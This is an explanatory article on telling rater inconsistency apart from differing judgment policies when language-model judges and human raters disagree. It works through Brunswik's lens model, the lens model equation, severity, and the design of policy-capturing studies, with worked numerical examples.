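# Telling inconsistency from different values when AI and human raters disagree

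## What can make a model and human raters disagree?

Language models now do many judging tasks that people used to do, such as rating chatbot replies for harm, picking the better of two answers and marking essays. The usual way to check such a model is to measure how closely its judgments agree with those people have already made on the same cases. Low agreement has at least two possible explanations. One or both sides may apply their standards inconsistently, or both may be consistent but give different weight to the same features of a case. Psychologists have worked on telling these apart in people since the 1950s, and researchers have recently begun to use their methods on language models.

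### One correlation, two explanations

Suppose a person and a model each rate the same few hundred chatbot replies for harm, from 0 to 10. The replies differ in how much dangerous detail they contain and in how plainly the user stated an intention to hurt someone. Detail and intent also range from 0 to 10 and vary independently, so a hostile user is no more likely than anyone else to have received a detailed reply. The person's ratings and the model's correlate at about 0.5, where 1 is a perfect positive linear relation and 0 is no linear relation.

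Suppose a person and a model hold the same standard but apply it inconsistently. Both weight detail four times as heavily as intent, so the harm score should be (4 × detail + intent) / 5. But the person gets tired, the model's output varies from run to run, and random error makes up half of the variance in each one's ratings. Their ratings will correlate at 0.5 even though they agree completely about what makes a reply harmful.

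Alternatively, both raters could be consistent but weigh detail and intent differently. The person uses the formula above and would give every reply exactly the same score next week. The model is just as consistent, but its formula is (detail + 4 × intent) / 5. If detail and intent vary equally widely, the correlation between the two raters' scores is (4 × 1 + 1 × 4) / (4² + 1²) = 8/17, or about 0.47. A few hundred replies would not be enough to distinguish this from a correlation of 0.5.

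A *rater* is a person or a model that judges a set of cases. A *cue* is a feature of a case that a rater can take into account, such as detail or intent. The *weight* of a cue is how much the rater's judgment changes when that cue changes and the others stay fixed. A *judgment policy* is the stable rule by which a rater turns cues into judgments. Researchers usually summarise a policy as a set of weights, but policies can also differ in ways this summary leaves out. For example, one rater may think that harm rises steadily with detail, while another thinks it jumps once the instructions are good enough to follow. One rater may add the cues together, while another thinks detail hardly matters unless the user is hostile.

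*Noise* is variation in one rater's judgments of the same case that no relevant difference explains. In their book *Noise*, Daniel Kahneman, Olivier Sibony and Cass Sunstein define the word more widely, as "unwanted variability in judgments", and include stable differences between judges. Doherty, Stewart and Holzworth (2021) object to that in *"Noise" and Social Judgment Theory*. Their tradition uses the term judgment policy for what the book calls "stable pattern noise", and they think it often reflects an honest difference of opinion. The narrower meaning is more useful here because the wider one covers both the careless pair and the steady pair.

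*Test-retest reliability* is how closely a rater's judgments of the same cases agree on separate occasions. It distinguishes the two pairs. If both models rate the replies again, the steady model will reproduce its ratings exactly, while the careless model's new ratings will correlate with its old ones at only 0.5, no higher than its correlation with the person's ratings.

Both patterns occur in practice, usually mixed. In *The Coin Flip Judge?*, Yagubyan (2026) had two small, old OpenAI models compare the same pairs of answers 50 times each. On average, 13.6% of the verdicts went against the model's own majority. The test was hard because the answers were deliberately close in quality, but these reversals are still noise. *LLM Judges Inconsistently Disagree Across Safety Criteria and Harm Categories* (2026) describes a case much like the steady pair, in which language models rating chatbot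 replies on safety criteria were reasonably consistent with themselves but still disagreed substantially with each other. They agreed more when the criterion had an explicit sign in the text, such as a refusal in reply to a request about violence.

When human raters agree closely with each other, noise in their ratings is unlikely to be the main cause of a substantial disagreement with a model. The disagreement could still come from the model's noise or its policy. In *When Consistency Does Not Mean Reliability* (2026), for example, nine human annotators' ratings correlated with each other at 0.967 on average, which could not happen if their ratings were noisy.

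### Disagreement in principle and in practice

The distinction goes back to Egon Brunswik, a psychologist of perception. He held that an organism has no direct access to what it needs to know about its surroundings and has to infer it from several cues, none fully reliable. In his lens model, the cues spread out from the thing being judged and come together again in the judgment, like light rays passing through a lens.

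His student Kenneth Hammond extended the model from perception to clinical judgment in 1955. Dhami and Mumpower (2018), in *Kenneth R. Hammond's contributions to the study of judgment and decision making*, describe two early studies by Hammond's students. In one, clinicians estimated patients' IQ from Rorschach inkblot tests, and the researchers could check the estimates against real IQ scores. In the other, clinicians used psychological test results to judge how patients responded to surgical anaesthesia. No objective measure of the response was available, so Hammond compared a medic's policy with a psychologist's. Comparing an AI model's judgments of how harmful replies are with a human panel's is much the same, because there is no objective measure to check either set of judgments against.

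In 1965 Hammond turned this comparison into a theory of conflict. He thought that people who wanted the same result could clash simply because they thought differently about how to reach it, whereas the standard explanations at the time, in the middle of the cold war, focused on the parties' motives. *Evolution of the interpersonal conflict paradigm* (Dhami and Olsson, 2008) explains that, in Hammond's theory, two people may disagree *in principle*, because they have different policies, as the steady pair do, or *in practice*, because they apply their policies inconsistently, as the careless pair do, or for both reasons.

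In his 1976 review of the research, Berndt Brehmer made the same distinction between systematic and non-systematic differences. Systematic differences are stable features of the two policies, such as unequal weights, and anyone who knows the policies can predict them. Non-systematic differences are random. In Brehmer's experiments, pairs who had moved towards a common policy kept disagreeing because they applied it less consistently than they had applied their old policies.

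Systematic and non-systematic differences also tend to have different causes. Dhami and Olsson cite work by Jeryl Mumpower and Thomas Stewart that traces systematic differences to poor feedback, poor information, overlapping cues and people's mistaken ideas of their own policies. Non-systematic differences grow when the task is unpredictable, when it involves a great deal of information, or when the judge is still learning it. Because that work is about people, it gives some idea of where to look in a language model but no evidence that the same causes operate there.

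People are bad at telling inconsistency from different values unaided. After a bitter three-month strike at the Dow Chemical Company in 1971, three negotiators from each side re-enacted the talks and rated 25 possible contracts that differed in length, wage increase and two other matters. Doherty and colleagues report that the weights the negotiators claimed to use did not match the weights in their ratings very closely. After years of bargaining, the negotiators were also confident that they understood their opponents' policies, but they were wrong. The researchers who ran the exercise argued that inconsistency makes such misunderstandings worse, because someone who sees an opponent judge identical circumstances differently on two occasions tends to suspect self-interest.

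Asking a language model to explain its ratings doesn't reliably show why it disagrees with human raters. Weller and Barkett (2026), in *Whose Alignment?*, cite earlier findings that a model's stated reasoning can differ from what drives its output.

*A Two-Phase Stability Study of LLM Judges and Bar Council Examiners* (2026), a study of essay marking in the Thai bar examination, gives an example of a real disagreement in principle. Three human examiners and three language models marked an answer in which the candidate had failed to name a legal citation. The raters' comments agreed on which citation was missing, but the raters disagreed about which band of the marking scheme such an answer belongs in, which the regulation doesn't specify. On all three contested marks, one examiner took a strict reading, the other two took a generous one, and the models fell in between. Random error would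 be very unlikely to produce such a consistent pattern.

However, a difference in weights may reflect different beliefs about facts or consequences rather than different values. Hammond and Janet Grassia observed in 1985 that people dispute facts, predictions and what to do, as well as what ought to be. The steady model may give intent so much weight because it considers malice worse than carelessness, if a model can be said to do so, or because its training data suggest that hostile users more often go on to cause harm. Both explanations would produce the same ratings, so distinguishing them would require changing what the rater believes about the consequences and seeing whether the weights change.

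### False disagreement and false agreement

Dhami and Olsson also cite Hammond and Grassia for two ways that individual judgments mislead an observer about the policies behind them.

*False disagreement* occurs when raters with the same policy give different answers. Take a reply that scores 5 on detail and 5 on intent. Both raters in the careless pair should rate it 5, but the person gives it 3 and the model gives it 7. A developer who looks only at this reply may conclude that the model is too strict and start rewriting its instructions, even though a second round could easily reverse the two ratings.

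*False agreement* is the reverse, where the policies differ but the answers match. Noise can cause it. A reply that scores 2 for detail and 7 for intent should get 3 from the steady person and 6 from the steady model, but if the model were less steady, it might give the reply a 3 and appear to agree. False agreement can also occur without noise when cues are correlated, because different policies then lead to similar judgments. Dhami and Mumpower trace this point to work by Mumpower and Hammond in 1974. For example, a reply that scores 8 on both detail and intent gets an 8 from both the steady person's formula and the steady model's.

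The effect on a whole test set can be large. Suppose the sample of replies is less well balanced, so that detailed replies nearly always went to hostile users and the two cues correlate at 0.9. The steady pair's policies haven't changed, but their ratings now correlate at 0.96, which a developer would reasonably take for near-perfect agreement. When the model is put into use and rates detailed replies to innocent users and vague replies to hostile ones, the agreement falls back towards 0.47. So a high agreement score is evidence of a shared policy only if the test set contains enough cases where one cue is present without the other.

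Weller and Barkett have the same worry about organisations that hand decisions to language models. They use the term "process misalignment" for cases where a model reaches the decision the organisation would have reached but weighs the information differently.

### Severity and misreading

Two more things can separate a model from human raters, and neither is quite noise or a difference in weights.

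The simpler cause is *severity*, a rater's tendency to score all cases higher or lower than others do. If the model gives every reply two points more than the person does, their ratings still correlate perfectly. Doherty and colleagues note that correlations do not reflect differences in means. But a developer who blocks every reply the model scores 7 or higher will block replies that the person rated 5. *MÖVE* (2026), a benchmark of language models for the German public sector, found such a gap between two models that judged the same outputs for faithfulness. Their average scores were 0.898 and 0.823. The benchmark also found that scores for the same output varied two to four times as much between judge models as they did when one model repeated its judgment ten times, so rerunning a single judge would have revealed little of the disagreement. Both comparisons are between models, and a gap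 between a model and people could be larger or smaller.

*Misreading* happens before any weighing. The model may overlook the sentence in which the user states a hostile purpose, or mistake a novelist's question for a real plan. It might then give intent as much weight as the human rater does and still produce a different rating, because it has misjudged the intent. A model that regularly misses hostile intent will look as if it gives intent little weight, and one that misses it only on some runs will look noisy.

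Researchers can only infer which cues a person used from that person's judgments. *Represented but misread* (2026) argues that researchers can study language models more closely, by examining their internal states. It describes the model's judgment as two lenses in series, with the first encoding the text's cues and the second turning the encoded information into an answer. A fault in either lens may lead to the same wrong rating. There was less doubt in the Thai examination, because the raters' own comments identified the same omission.

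### What "miscalibrated" means, and why the cause matters

*Miscalibrated values* are weights that differ systematically from those of a stated reference, such as a panel of people or an institution's policy. Without a reference, the term has no definite meaning. The difference between the steady model's weights and the person's is symmetrical, and the ratings don't show that either set is correct, so the difference alone doesn't make the model's values miscalibrated.

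The assessment of a model can depend on which reference it is compared with. In the Thai study, the models' agreement score depended on whether the strict examiner's reading or the generous one was treated as correct, and both readings were consistent with the regulation. Existing human practice is also not always a suitable reference. The historical credit decisions that Weller and Barkett analysed gave some weight to applicants' sex and to whether they were foreign workers, so a model that matched those decisions perfectly would have done the same. Choosing a reference is partly a moral and legal question that statistics can't settle.

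What helps with a disagreement depends on its cause. If the cause is noise, averaging repeated ratings helps. If the careless model rates each reply ten times and the developer averages the ratings, the model's correlation with the person's single ratings rises from 0.5 to about 0.67. More model ratings cannot raise it much above 0.7, because the person's own noise remains. If the person also rates everything ten times, the correlation between the averages reaches about 0.91. Yagubyan found a similar benefit with real models, where a majority vote over 11 runs matched the majority over 50 runs 95% of the time on average. This shows only that voting makes the model's answers more stable, since the majority over 50 runs may still differ from what people would say.

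For the steady pair, averaging repeated ratings leaves the correlation at 0.47, because ten identical ratings have the same mean as one. The correlation will stay there until someone changes either the model's weights or the person's.

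## How does the lens model equation separate shared policy from consistency?

The careless and steady pairs were easy to tell apart because the example gave their formulas. With real raters, a developer has only the ratings and each reply's scores on the cues. The lens model equation uses these to break down the agreement between two raters into how similar their policies are and how closely each rater's judgments follow a policy.

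Ledyard Tucker put the equation into its standard form in 1964. Researchers have mostly used it to study accuracy, by comparing people's judgments with the facts. *A Critical Meta-Analysis of Lens Model Studies in Human Judgment and Decision-Making* (Kaufmann, Reips and Wittmann, 2013) describes a study in which doctors judged the severity of a cancer from biopsy slides, and the researchers compared those judgments with how many months the patients lived. When there is no fact to compare with, a second rater's judgment can take its place, as Dhami and Olsson explain, and the algebra stays the same.

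### Deriving the equation

Suppose a person and a model have rated the same replies. A linear regression of the person's ratings, Y₁, on the cues finds the weights that reproduce the ratings with the smallest total squared error. It splits every rating into a part that those weights predict, P₁, and a remainder called the residual, E₁. A regression of the model's ratings, Y₂, on the same cues gives a similar split:

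Y₁ = P₁ + E₁ and Y₂ = P₂ + E₂

The next step uses covariance, which measures how far two sets of numbers rise and fall together before any adjustment for how widely each set varies. The covariance of two sums is the sum of the covariances of their parts, so

cov(Y₁, Y₂) = cov(P₁, P₂) + cov(P₁, E₂) + cov(E₁, P₂) + cov(E₁, E₂)

The two middle terms are zero. Least-squares regression leaves residuals that are uncorrelated with every cue, because if a correlation remained, changing that cue's weight would make the errors smaller. P₁ is a weighted sum of the cues (plus a constant), so it can't correlate with E₂, even though E₂ comes from the other rater's regression. This is why both regressions have to use the same cues and the same cases.

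What remains is one covariance between the predictions and one between the residuals. To turn these into correlations, let R₁ be the correlation between the person's actual ratings and the predicted ones. The predictions then account for a share R₁² of the variance in the person's ratings and the residuals for the other 1 − R₁². The standard deviation of the predictions is therefore R₁ times that of the ratings, and the standard deviation of the residuals is √(1−R₁²) times that of the ratings. The same holds for the model with R₂. Dividing the whole equation by the standard deviations of the two sets of ratings gives

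r = G·R₁·R₂ + C·√(1−R₁²)·√(1−R₂²)

The terms have the following meanings:

- r is the agreement between the two raters, the ordinary correlation between their ratings.
- G is *policy similarity*, the correlation between the ratings that the two fitted linear policies predict. It is the agreement the raters would show if each followed its fitted policy exactly.
- R₁ and R₂ are each rater's *linear consistency*, or how well a linear policy reproduces that rater's judgments.
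- C is the correlation between the residuals. It is positive if the two raters tend to depart from their linear policies in the same direction on the same cases.

The equation is true of any set of ratings, whatever produced them. Any mistakes come from how people interpret the terms.

### The same agreement with opposite causes

Real pairs are less tidy than the two in the original example. More realistic versions of those two might have the values below, with C at zero in both.

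| | G | R of each rater | Agreement now | Agreement if both R rose to 1 | Agreement if G rose to 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Careless pair | 0.95 | 0.70 | 0.47 | 0.95 | 0.49 |
| Steady pair | 0.52 | 0.95 | 0.47 | 0.52 | 0.90 |

The two pairs have the same agreement score but need opposite remedies. The careless pair already share nearly all of their policy, so meeting to settle their differences over detail and intent could raise their agreement by only 0.02. Applying the policy more carefully would raise it far more, as would averaging repeated ratings if the inconsistency is noise. For the steady pair, perfect consistency would add only 0.05, while a common policy would nearly double their agreement.

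Because the equation multiplies the two R values, even moderate inconsistency lowers agreement considerably. If two raters have identical linear policies, an R of 0.80 each, and unrelated residuals, their judgments will correlate at only 0.64.

G depends on the cases as well as the policies. When correlated cues raised the original steady pair's agreement to 0.96, their G was also 0.96, although their weights had not changed. Dhami and Olsson report a 1975 experiment by Brehmer in which people agreed more when the cues were correlated, although their policies had converged less. A developer should therefore check the weights as well as G.

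Noise can also lower the estimate of G if there are too few cases. Suppose two raters have exactly the same policy and noise makes up half the variance in each one's ratings. With 10 cues and only 50 cases, the regressions will fit some of the noise, and the two sets of predictions will correlate at about 0.83 even though the true G is 1. With two cues and 300 cases, the correlation is about 0.99. A low G from a small study may therefore be due entirely to overfitting.

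### Why a low R does not prove noise

The diagnosis of the careless pair treats whatever the linear policy fails to reproduce as noise. That may be wrong, because the residual also contains any stable habit that the regression could not represent.

Suppose a rater gives a reply 10 if its detail score is above 5 and 0 otherwise. This rater is perfectly consistent, but if the replies are spread evenly over the scale, a straight line fits the ratings with an R of only 0.87. Another rater multiplies detail by intent, so detail hardly matters unless the user is hostile. This interaction between cues lowers R to about 0.93, even with no noise. A curved relationship can lower R further. If a rater marks answers down equally for being too short and too long, a regression on length may give a weight and an R of zero.

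Omitted cues are probably the most common problem when the cases are texts, because no list of cues covers everything a reader might notice. Suppose half of the variance in a rater's harm ratings comes from signs that the user is a child, which the researcher didn't record. If those signs are unrelated to detail and intent, the rater's R will be 0.71, the same as if that half were noise.

Scholten, Schumacher and Kelber (2026), in *Brunswik’s fundamental principle explained*, raise another difficulty: people change how they use cues as they gain experience. A regression that fits one set of weights to a whole session can't show when this happened. For example, a rater who begins the session by judging on detail alone and moves steadily to judging on intent alone will have an R of about 0.87, even if every rating followed exactly from the weights the rater was using at the time.

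### What repeated cases add

Having the rater judge the same cases again makes it possible to tell noise from stable habits. A jump at 5, a multiplication or a reaction to childlike language will all come out the same way the second time, and noise won't. If the noise on the two occasions is independent and equally large, test-retest reliability equals the share of the variance that is stable. The variance in a rater's judgments then has three parts:

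- R² is the linear policy.
- Reliability minus R² is stable policy that the linear model has missed.
- 1 minus reliability is noise.

If a rater has an R of 0.71 and a reliability of 0.90, the linear model explains 50% of the variance in their ratings, another 40% is reliable variance that the model misses, and 10% is noise. Noise is therefore only a fifth of the residual. If the reliability were 0.50, the whole residual would be noise. R is the same in both cases, so it can't be used to tell them apart.

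The split depends on the repeat session measuring reliability fairly. People who remember their first answers will look more reliable than they are, while people who are still learning will look less reliable because their change of policy between the two sessions counts as noise.

Doherty and colleagues write that occasion noise, the term in *Noise* for variation in one judge's ratings of the same case, "can be estimated by" 1 − R². But by the reasoning above, 1 − R² is an upper limit on this noise and equals it only if the rater's stable policy is entirely linear and the regression includes every cue the rater uses.

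Defenders of the view that regression can separate noise from consistent judgment point out that a fitted policy predicts a rater's judgments of new cases, and that people can recognise their own policies. In a study by Barbara Reilly and Michael Doherty, 40 accounting students rated 160 job offers that differed on 19 attributes. Eleven of the students came back later, and seven of them picked out their own weights from all 40 sets, where guessing would have given well under one correct answer. This is good evidence that the linear part of a policy is real, but it doesn't test whether the rest is noise.

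Kaufmann and colleagues combined 31 studies in which people judged cases without feedback, and found an average R of 0.77. They also cite a review by Robert Ashton, in which the test-retest reliability of professional judgments averaged 0.78 overall and 0.73 in medicine. As a rough check, the table compares these published averages with the invented rater's figures.

| | R | Reliability | Linear policy | Stable but unmodelled | Noise | 1 − R² |
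|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Invented rater | 0.71 | 0.90 | 0.50 | 0.40 | 0.10 | 0.50 |
| Average, all fields | 0.77 | 0.78 | 0.59 | 0.19 | 0.22 | 0.41 |
| Average, medicine | 0.81 | 0.73 | 0.66 | 0.07 | 0.27 | 0.34 |

On these averages, the shortcut works fairly well in medicine, where it gives 0.34 compared with 0.27. Across all fields, it nearly doubles the noise estimate. The comparison is crude because the R values and the reliabilities come from different sets of studies, but it suggests that much of what researchers have called inconsistency may be policy that their regressions missed. Kaufmann and colleagues also conflate the two when they define R, in a single sentence, as both the reliability of a person's judgments and the correlation with the cues.

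The difference matters most when R is low. Doherty and colleagues describe a study in which 16 managers at an insurance company judged candidates for sales jobs from files with 66 cues each. The managers' R values, checked on new cases, ranged from 0.45 to 0.70, which Doherty and colleagues call "low to moderate consistency". For the manager with the lowest R, the shortcut would attribute 80% of the variance to noise. If that manager was about as reliable as the average professional, noise was nearer 22%, and most of the remaining variance came from a policy that the regression failed to capture.

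A later study of university salaries by two of the same researchers could measure consistency directly, because 25 of its 175 profiles appeared twice. Repeat ratings are even easier to collect from a language model, which can rate the same replies again in minutes, so there is little reason to estimate a model's noise from R.

### What a positive C reveals

If the noise in two raters' judgments is independent, C is about zero. A C clearly above zero therefore means the raters share something the linear model left out. They may both react to a cue the researcher didn't record, or both think that harm rises sharply at the same level of detail.

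Suppose the careless pair, with a G of 0.95 and an R of 0.70 each, had a C of 0.5. Their agreement would be 0.72 instead of 0.47, and the extra 0.25 or so would come entirely from things outside the regression. Calling the residuals noise would then be a mistake, and a better list of cues would probably raise both R values.

C can't be high unless both residuals contain a lot of stable policy. If 80% of each residual is stable, as it is for the invented rater with a reliability of 0.90, C could reach 0.8. If the residuals are all independent noise, C will stay near zero however alike the raters are.

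A C of zero is harder to interpret. Dhami and Olsson point out that the raters may have different unmodelled policies, or that one of them may have no unmodelled variation to share. In the first case, one rater might respond to signs that the user is a child and the other to spelling mistakes. C can also be negative, for instance if swearing makes one rater more worried but reassures the other that the user is only venting.

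Many researchers drop the C term because it is usually small. In *Determinants of linear judgment*, a meta-analysis of lens model studies, Karelaia and Hogarth (2007) found an average C of 0.05, but they counted it as zero in the many experiments that did not report it. The average was 0.03 when the researcher supplied the cue values, 0.13 when people had to work out the cues for themselves, and 0.17 among experts. These figures come from comparing judges with the facts, not with each other. Even so, a person and a model reading whole conversations both have to find the cues for themselves, so it would be unwise to assume that their C is zero.

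### Brehmer's conflict experiments

The equation helps explain why the pairs in Brehmer's experiments of the 1960s and 1970s kept disagreeing after their policies had converged. In the standard design, as Dhami and Olsson describe it, the researchers first trained two people separately to rely on different cues. They then brought the two together, without telling them that their policies differed, to work on problems unlike those either had trained on. On each problem, the participants judged alone, told each other their answers, and discussed any difference until they agreed on a joint answer. Each then wrote down a private final judgment. If there was a correct answer, they learned it at the end.

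The participants gave up their old policies faster than they took up new ones, and in between their judgments followed no policy very closely. G rose while R fell, so their disagreement hardly changed. In an invented example, a pair's G rises from 0.40 to 0.80 while each person's R falls from 0.95 to 0.70, and their agreement moves only from 0.36 to 0.39. Someone who looked only at agreement would conclude that the discussions had achieved almost nothing, although the pair had settled most of the difference between their policies.

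It is less certain how much of the fall in R was noise. These people were changing their weights, and a regression with fixed weights counts steady change as inconsistency, as in the example of the rater who moved from detail to intent. Either way, agreement may not rise until some time after two policies have converged. The same could happen with a human panel that has just switched to new rating guidelines, so low agreement in the first week would not show that the panel had rejected them.

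People also agreed less when the cues predicted the right answer poorly, and Brehmer traced this to lower consistency, not to a wider gap between their policies. Tasks that called for a curved relation between cue and judgment had a similar effect. When the researchers had taught one participant the best policy, the other participant learned it from the first if the task was predictable. If it was unpredictable, both at first relied less on what they had learned, and the well-taught participant returned to the original policy only after feedback showed that it worked. Without feedback, people tended to compromise, because that reduced the conflict and nobody could see whether it made the answers worse.

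All of these participants had learned their policies in a laboratory. In 1969 the psychologist Leon Rappoport questioned whether differences people bring from ordinary life would behave the same way. In a 1976 review, Brehmer noted that many of the findings also held for real tasks. By then, Hammond and Brehmer had written POLICY, a computer program that let people in a dispute see their own and each other's weights and try out changes. This feedback could reduce conflict faster.

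### Typical values of G and R

In a working paper, Karelaia and Hogarth gathered results from 259 judgment tasks in 78 papers, with almost 320,000 individual judgments. The averages given here are from that version. They may differ a little from those in the published version, *Determinants of linear judgment* (2008), which covers 249 tasks from 86 papers.

People's judgments correlated with the facts at 0.55 on average. Mean R was 0.80. Mean G was 0.81 and its median was 0.91, which implies that a minority of tasks with very low G pulled the mean down. But this G measures how closely a judge's policy matches the weights that best predict the facts. It doesn't show how similar people's policies are to each other, because the meta-analysis left out the conflict studies, which compared two people.

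R involves only one judge, so it carries over more easily. An R of 0.80 means a linear policy accounts for 64% of the variance in a typical person's judgments. R also varied less with the task than G did. G averaged 0.71 with more than three cues and 0.88 with fewer, while R showed no relation to the number of cues. G was also higher in studies where people could learn the task (0.85) than in those where they couldn't (0.70). That may be why Kaufmann and colleagues, who excluded learning studies, found a lower average G of 0.63 but about the same R.

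The meta-analysis also offers some evidence about what the residuals contain. Karelaia and Hogarth estimate that replacing each judge with a formula that used the judge's own fitted weights would have raised average accuracy from 0.55 to 0.64. On balance, then, whatever the linear policies left out made the judgments worse. Much of it was probably noise, but a stable bad habit would have done the same harm, and distinguishing the two requires repeated cases. These figures are also averages of study averages. Few of the original papers gave figures for individuals, so the meta-analysis provides little information about how much people differ from one another.

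### Differences in mean and spread

Every term in the lens model equation is a correlation, so the equation doesn't measure severity or any tendency to squeeze all scores towards the middle of the scale. Doherty and colleagues mention an extension by Thomas Stewart and Cynthia Lusk that covers differences in both means and spread. It builds on a skill score that the meteorologist Allan Murphy devised for weather forecasts.

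The score starts from the average squared difference between two sets of ratings, and treats one set as the standard. Let the person's ratings be the standard, with mean m₁ and standard deviation s₁, and let the model's be m₂ and s₂. Then

skill = r² − (r − s₂/s₁)² − ((m₂ − m₁)/s₁)²

A score of 1 means the two sets of ratings are identical. The model would score 0 if it gave every reply the person's average rating. The second term on the right penalizes the wrong spread, and the third penalizes the wrong mean, which is severity. Stewart and Lusk replaced r with the terms of the lens model equation, so that policy, consistency, spread and severity all appear in one equation.

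Suppose a person's and a model's ratings correlate at 0.9 and both have a standard deviation of 2, but the person's average rating is 5 and the model's is 7. The skill score is 0.81 − 0.01 − 1, or −0.20. Despite the high correlation, the model's ratings are further from the person's than if it had rated every reply 5. Subtracting two points from each of the model's ratings raises the score to 0.80.

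If the averages match but the model's standard deviation is only 0.5, the skill score is 0.39. Assuming the ratings follow a bell curve, a developer who blocks every reply rated 7 or above would block about one in six using the person's ratings and almost none using the model's. Multiplying the distance of each model score from the model's average by four fixes this, again without changing the model's weights.

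Stewart and Lusk also split consistency into how reliably a forecaster reads the cues from the raw material and how reliably the forecaster combines them. A regression on cue scores that the researcher supplies can't separate the two, because those scores don't show how the rater read each cue.

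## How are a rater's weights estimated from its judgments?

R and G both come from regressions, so they are only as trustworthy as the cases and judgments used in those regressions. *Policy capturing* estimates a rater's judgment policy by regressing the rater's judgments on the cues. A researcher chooses the cues, builds cases in which they vary, collects judgments, fits a regression for each rater, and checks it on cases not used in the fit. Researchers in some fields call this conjoint analysis, and Aguinis and Bradley (2014), in *Best Practice Recommendations for Designing and Implementing Experimental Vignette Methodology Studies*, treat the two as virtually the same method. They recommend it for studying influences that people don't state openly or may not be fully aware of.

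### Choosing the cues and building the cases

A regression can't give a weight to a cue that never varies, so the choice of cues limits what a study can find. *Using judgement analysis to identify dietitians' referral prioritisation for assessment* shows how researchers usually choose them. Its six cues came from policy documents, practitioners' experience and published research, and a panel of five experienced dietitians then debated and revised them. Every invented patient was 65 years old and had no stated gender, because neither age nor gender should affect who gets seen first. This kept the cases simple, but the study couldn't show whether age or gender did affect the dietitians' decisions. A developer who suspects that a model responds to something it should ignore has to vary that thing across the cases.

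The simplest way to build cases is to use every combination of cue values. Aguinis and Bradley describe a study in which people rated 32 job applicants, one for each combination of five cues with two values each (2⁵ = 32). The number of combinations grows quickly, and six cues with three values each would need 729 cases. The dietitian study therefore used a fractional factorial design, a subset of the combinations that still lets the regression separate the effects of the cues.

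With chatbot replies, someone also has to write a text to fit each combination. Adding dangerous detail to a reply usually makes it longer, so the researcher needs to keep length constant or record it as another cue. Otherwise the estimated weight for detail will include any effect of length.

### Uncorrelated cues or realistic ones

Using every combination equally often makes the cues uncorrelated, and this makes their weights easier to estimate. The standard error of a weight, which measures how far the estimate is likely to be from the true value, is

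SE(b) = (s_Y / s_X) × √[(1 − R²) / ((1 − R_X²)(m − k − 1))]

Here s_Y and s_X are the standard deviations of the judgments and of the cue, m is the number of cases, and k is the number of cues. R is the rater's linear consistency, and R_X is the multiple correlation between this cue and the others. With only two cues, correlated at 0.8, 1 − R_X² is 0.36, so the study needs nearly three times as many cases to estimate the weights as precisely as with uncorrelated cues. At a correlation of 0.9, it needs more than five times as many.

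The argument for realistic cases goes back to Brunswik, who wanted researchers to sample cases from the population they hoped to draw conclusions about, an approach he called representative design. Uncorrelated cues produce some odd combinations, such as a detailed recipe for poison in reply to a question about houseplants. Raters may take such a case for a mistake, or judge it differently from a real one. As a compromise, Hammond proposed constructing cases whose cues have the same ranges and correlations as those of real cases. But Dhami and Mumpower report that few researchers have used either form of representative design, and that Hammond admitted he hadn't always done so himself.

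Using realistic cases can make a rater's weights harder to estimate, as two studies of how nurses assess patients' risk illustrate. *The effect of improving task representativeness on capturing nurses’ risk assessment judgements* used 20 real patient cases with five cues, such as heart rate and temperature. Six pairs of cues correlated at between 0.475 and 0.616, and the researchers concluded that they had too few cases to analyse all five cues. *Capturing judgement strategies in risk assessments with improved quality of clinical information* had the same difficulty and points out that the obvious solution, using many more cases, may bore people and change how they judge.

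One way around this is to estimate the weights on cases whose cues are uncorrelated, then test them on real cases. This works only if raters keep the same policy when the mix of cases changes. *Measuring the importance of cues in policy capturing* (1982) tested that with 14 people who judged cases under three patterns of cue correlation. Their raw weights (the change in the judgment per unit of a cue) did not change significantly, but their standardised weights, which measure both the judgment and the cue in standard deviations, did. With so few people, the experiment could have missed small shifts in the raw weights, but it gives some reason to think that raw weights carry over to real cases.

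### How many cases, and how many repeats

Ray Cooksey's 1996 textbook on judgment analysis gives a common rule of thumb of 5 to 10 cases per cue. *A note on determining the number of cues used in judgment analysis* (Beckstead, 2007) also cites Thomas Stewart's minimum of 50 cases for 4 to 10 uncorrelated cues, and Cooksey's view that the best number may be closer to 80 or 90.

Five cases per cue, the lower end of the rule, gives very rough estimates. Suppose a rater with an R of 0.80 gives equal weight to six uncorrelated cues, each with a standardised weight of 0.33. With 30 cases, the 95% confidence interval for one of these weights would run from about 0.07 to 0.59, so the researcher could hardly tell whether the cue was a minor consideration or the most important one. The interval would narrow to between 0.16 and 0.49 with 60 cases, and to between 0.20 and 0.46 with 90.

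Human raters can judge this many cases, but not many more. Stewart found that most people could make 40 to 75 judgments an hour. Beckstead reports that 77 students took an hour and a quarter on average to judge 100 cases with six or twelve cues. A language model has no such limit, so when a model is compared with people, most of the uncertainty will usually be about the people's weights.

The rater should judge some cases twice, because only repeats can separate noise from policy that the regression has missed. Zhu (2021) found that only 164 of 955 policy-capturing studies reported test-retest reliability. The average reliability in those studies was 0.78, the same as in Ashton's review of professional judgment.

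A handful of repeated cases is too few to estimate a rater's reliability precisely. The nurse study with 20 patient cases repeated five of them. If a rater's first and second ratings of five cases correlated at 0.78, the 95% interval for the true reliability would run from about −0.33 to 0.98. With 25 repeats, as in the university salary study, the same correlation would give an interval from 0.56 to 0.90. Repeats should also be scattered among the other cases, so that people are less likely to recognise them. A language model should rate each case in a fresh conversation, or its earlier ratings may influence the later ones.

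### Fitting the regression and checking it on new cases

Each rater needs a separate regression. Suppose half of a panel judges harm by detail alone and the other half by intent alone. A single regression on everyone's ratings would give the two cues equal weight, and a model adjusted to match it would follow a policy that nobody on the panel holds.

Researchers have often used significance tests to decide which cues a rater used. Beckstead argues that this is a mistake, because a weight may fail the test only because the study was too small. In a worked example with six cues and 30 cases, one cue's weight of 0.267 (standard error 0.146) was not significant. If that were the true weight, a study of that size would fail to detect it 58% of the time. With ten more cases and the same estimate, the weight would have been significant.

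The problem has affected published conclusions. In a 1978 study, seven expert livestock judges rated breeding pigs in two formats. From 128 written descriptions with 11 uncorrelated cues, the researchers concluded that the judges used 10.1 cues on average. From eight photographs, each judged twice, they concluded that the average was 0.9, and they attributed the drop to correlations between the cues in the photographs. When Beckstead calculated the effect sizes, many cues were more strongly related to the judgments of photographs than to the judgments of descriptions. With only 16 judgments of photographs per person, the significance tests could detect very little. Reporting each weight with its confidence interval is safer than counting the significant weights.

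A better test of a fitted policy is whether it predicts the rater's judgments of new cases. If a rater scored 200 cases at random, a regression on 66 cues would still produce an R of about 0.58, but it would predict the rater's scores on new cases no better than chance.

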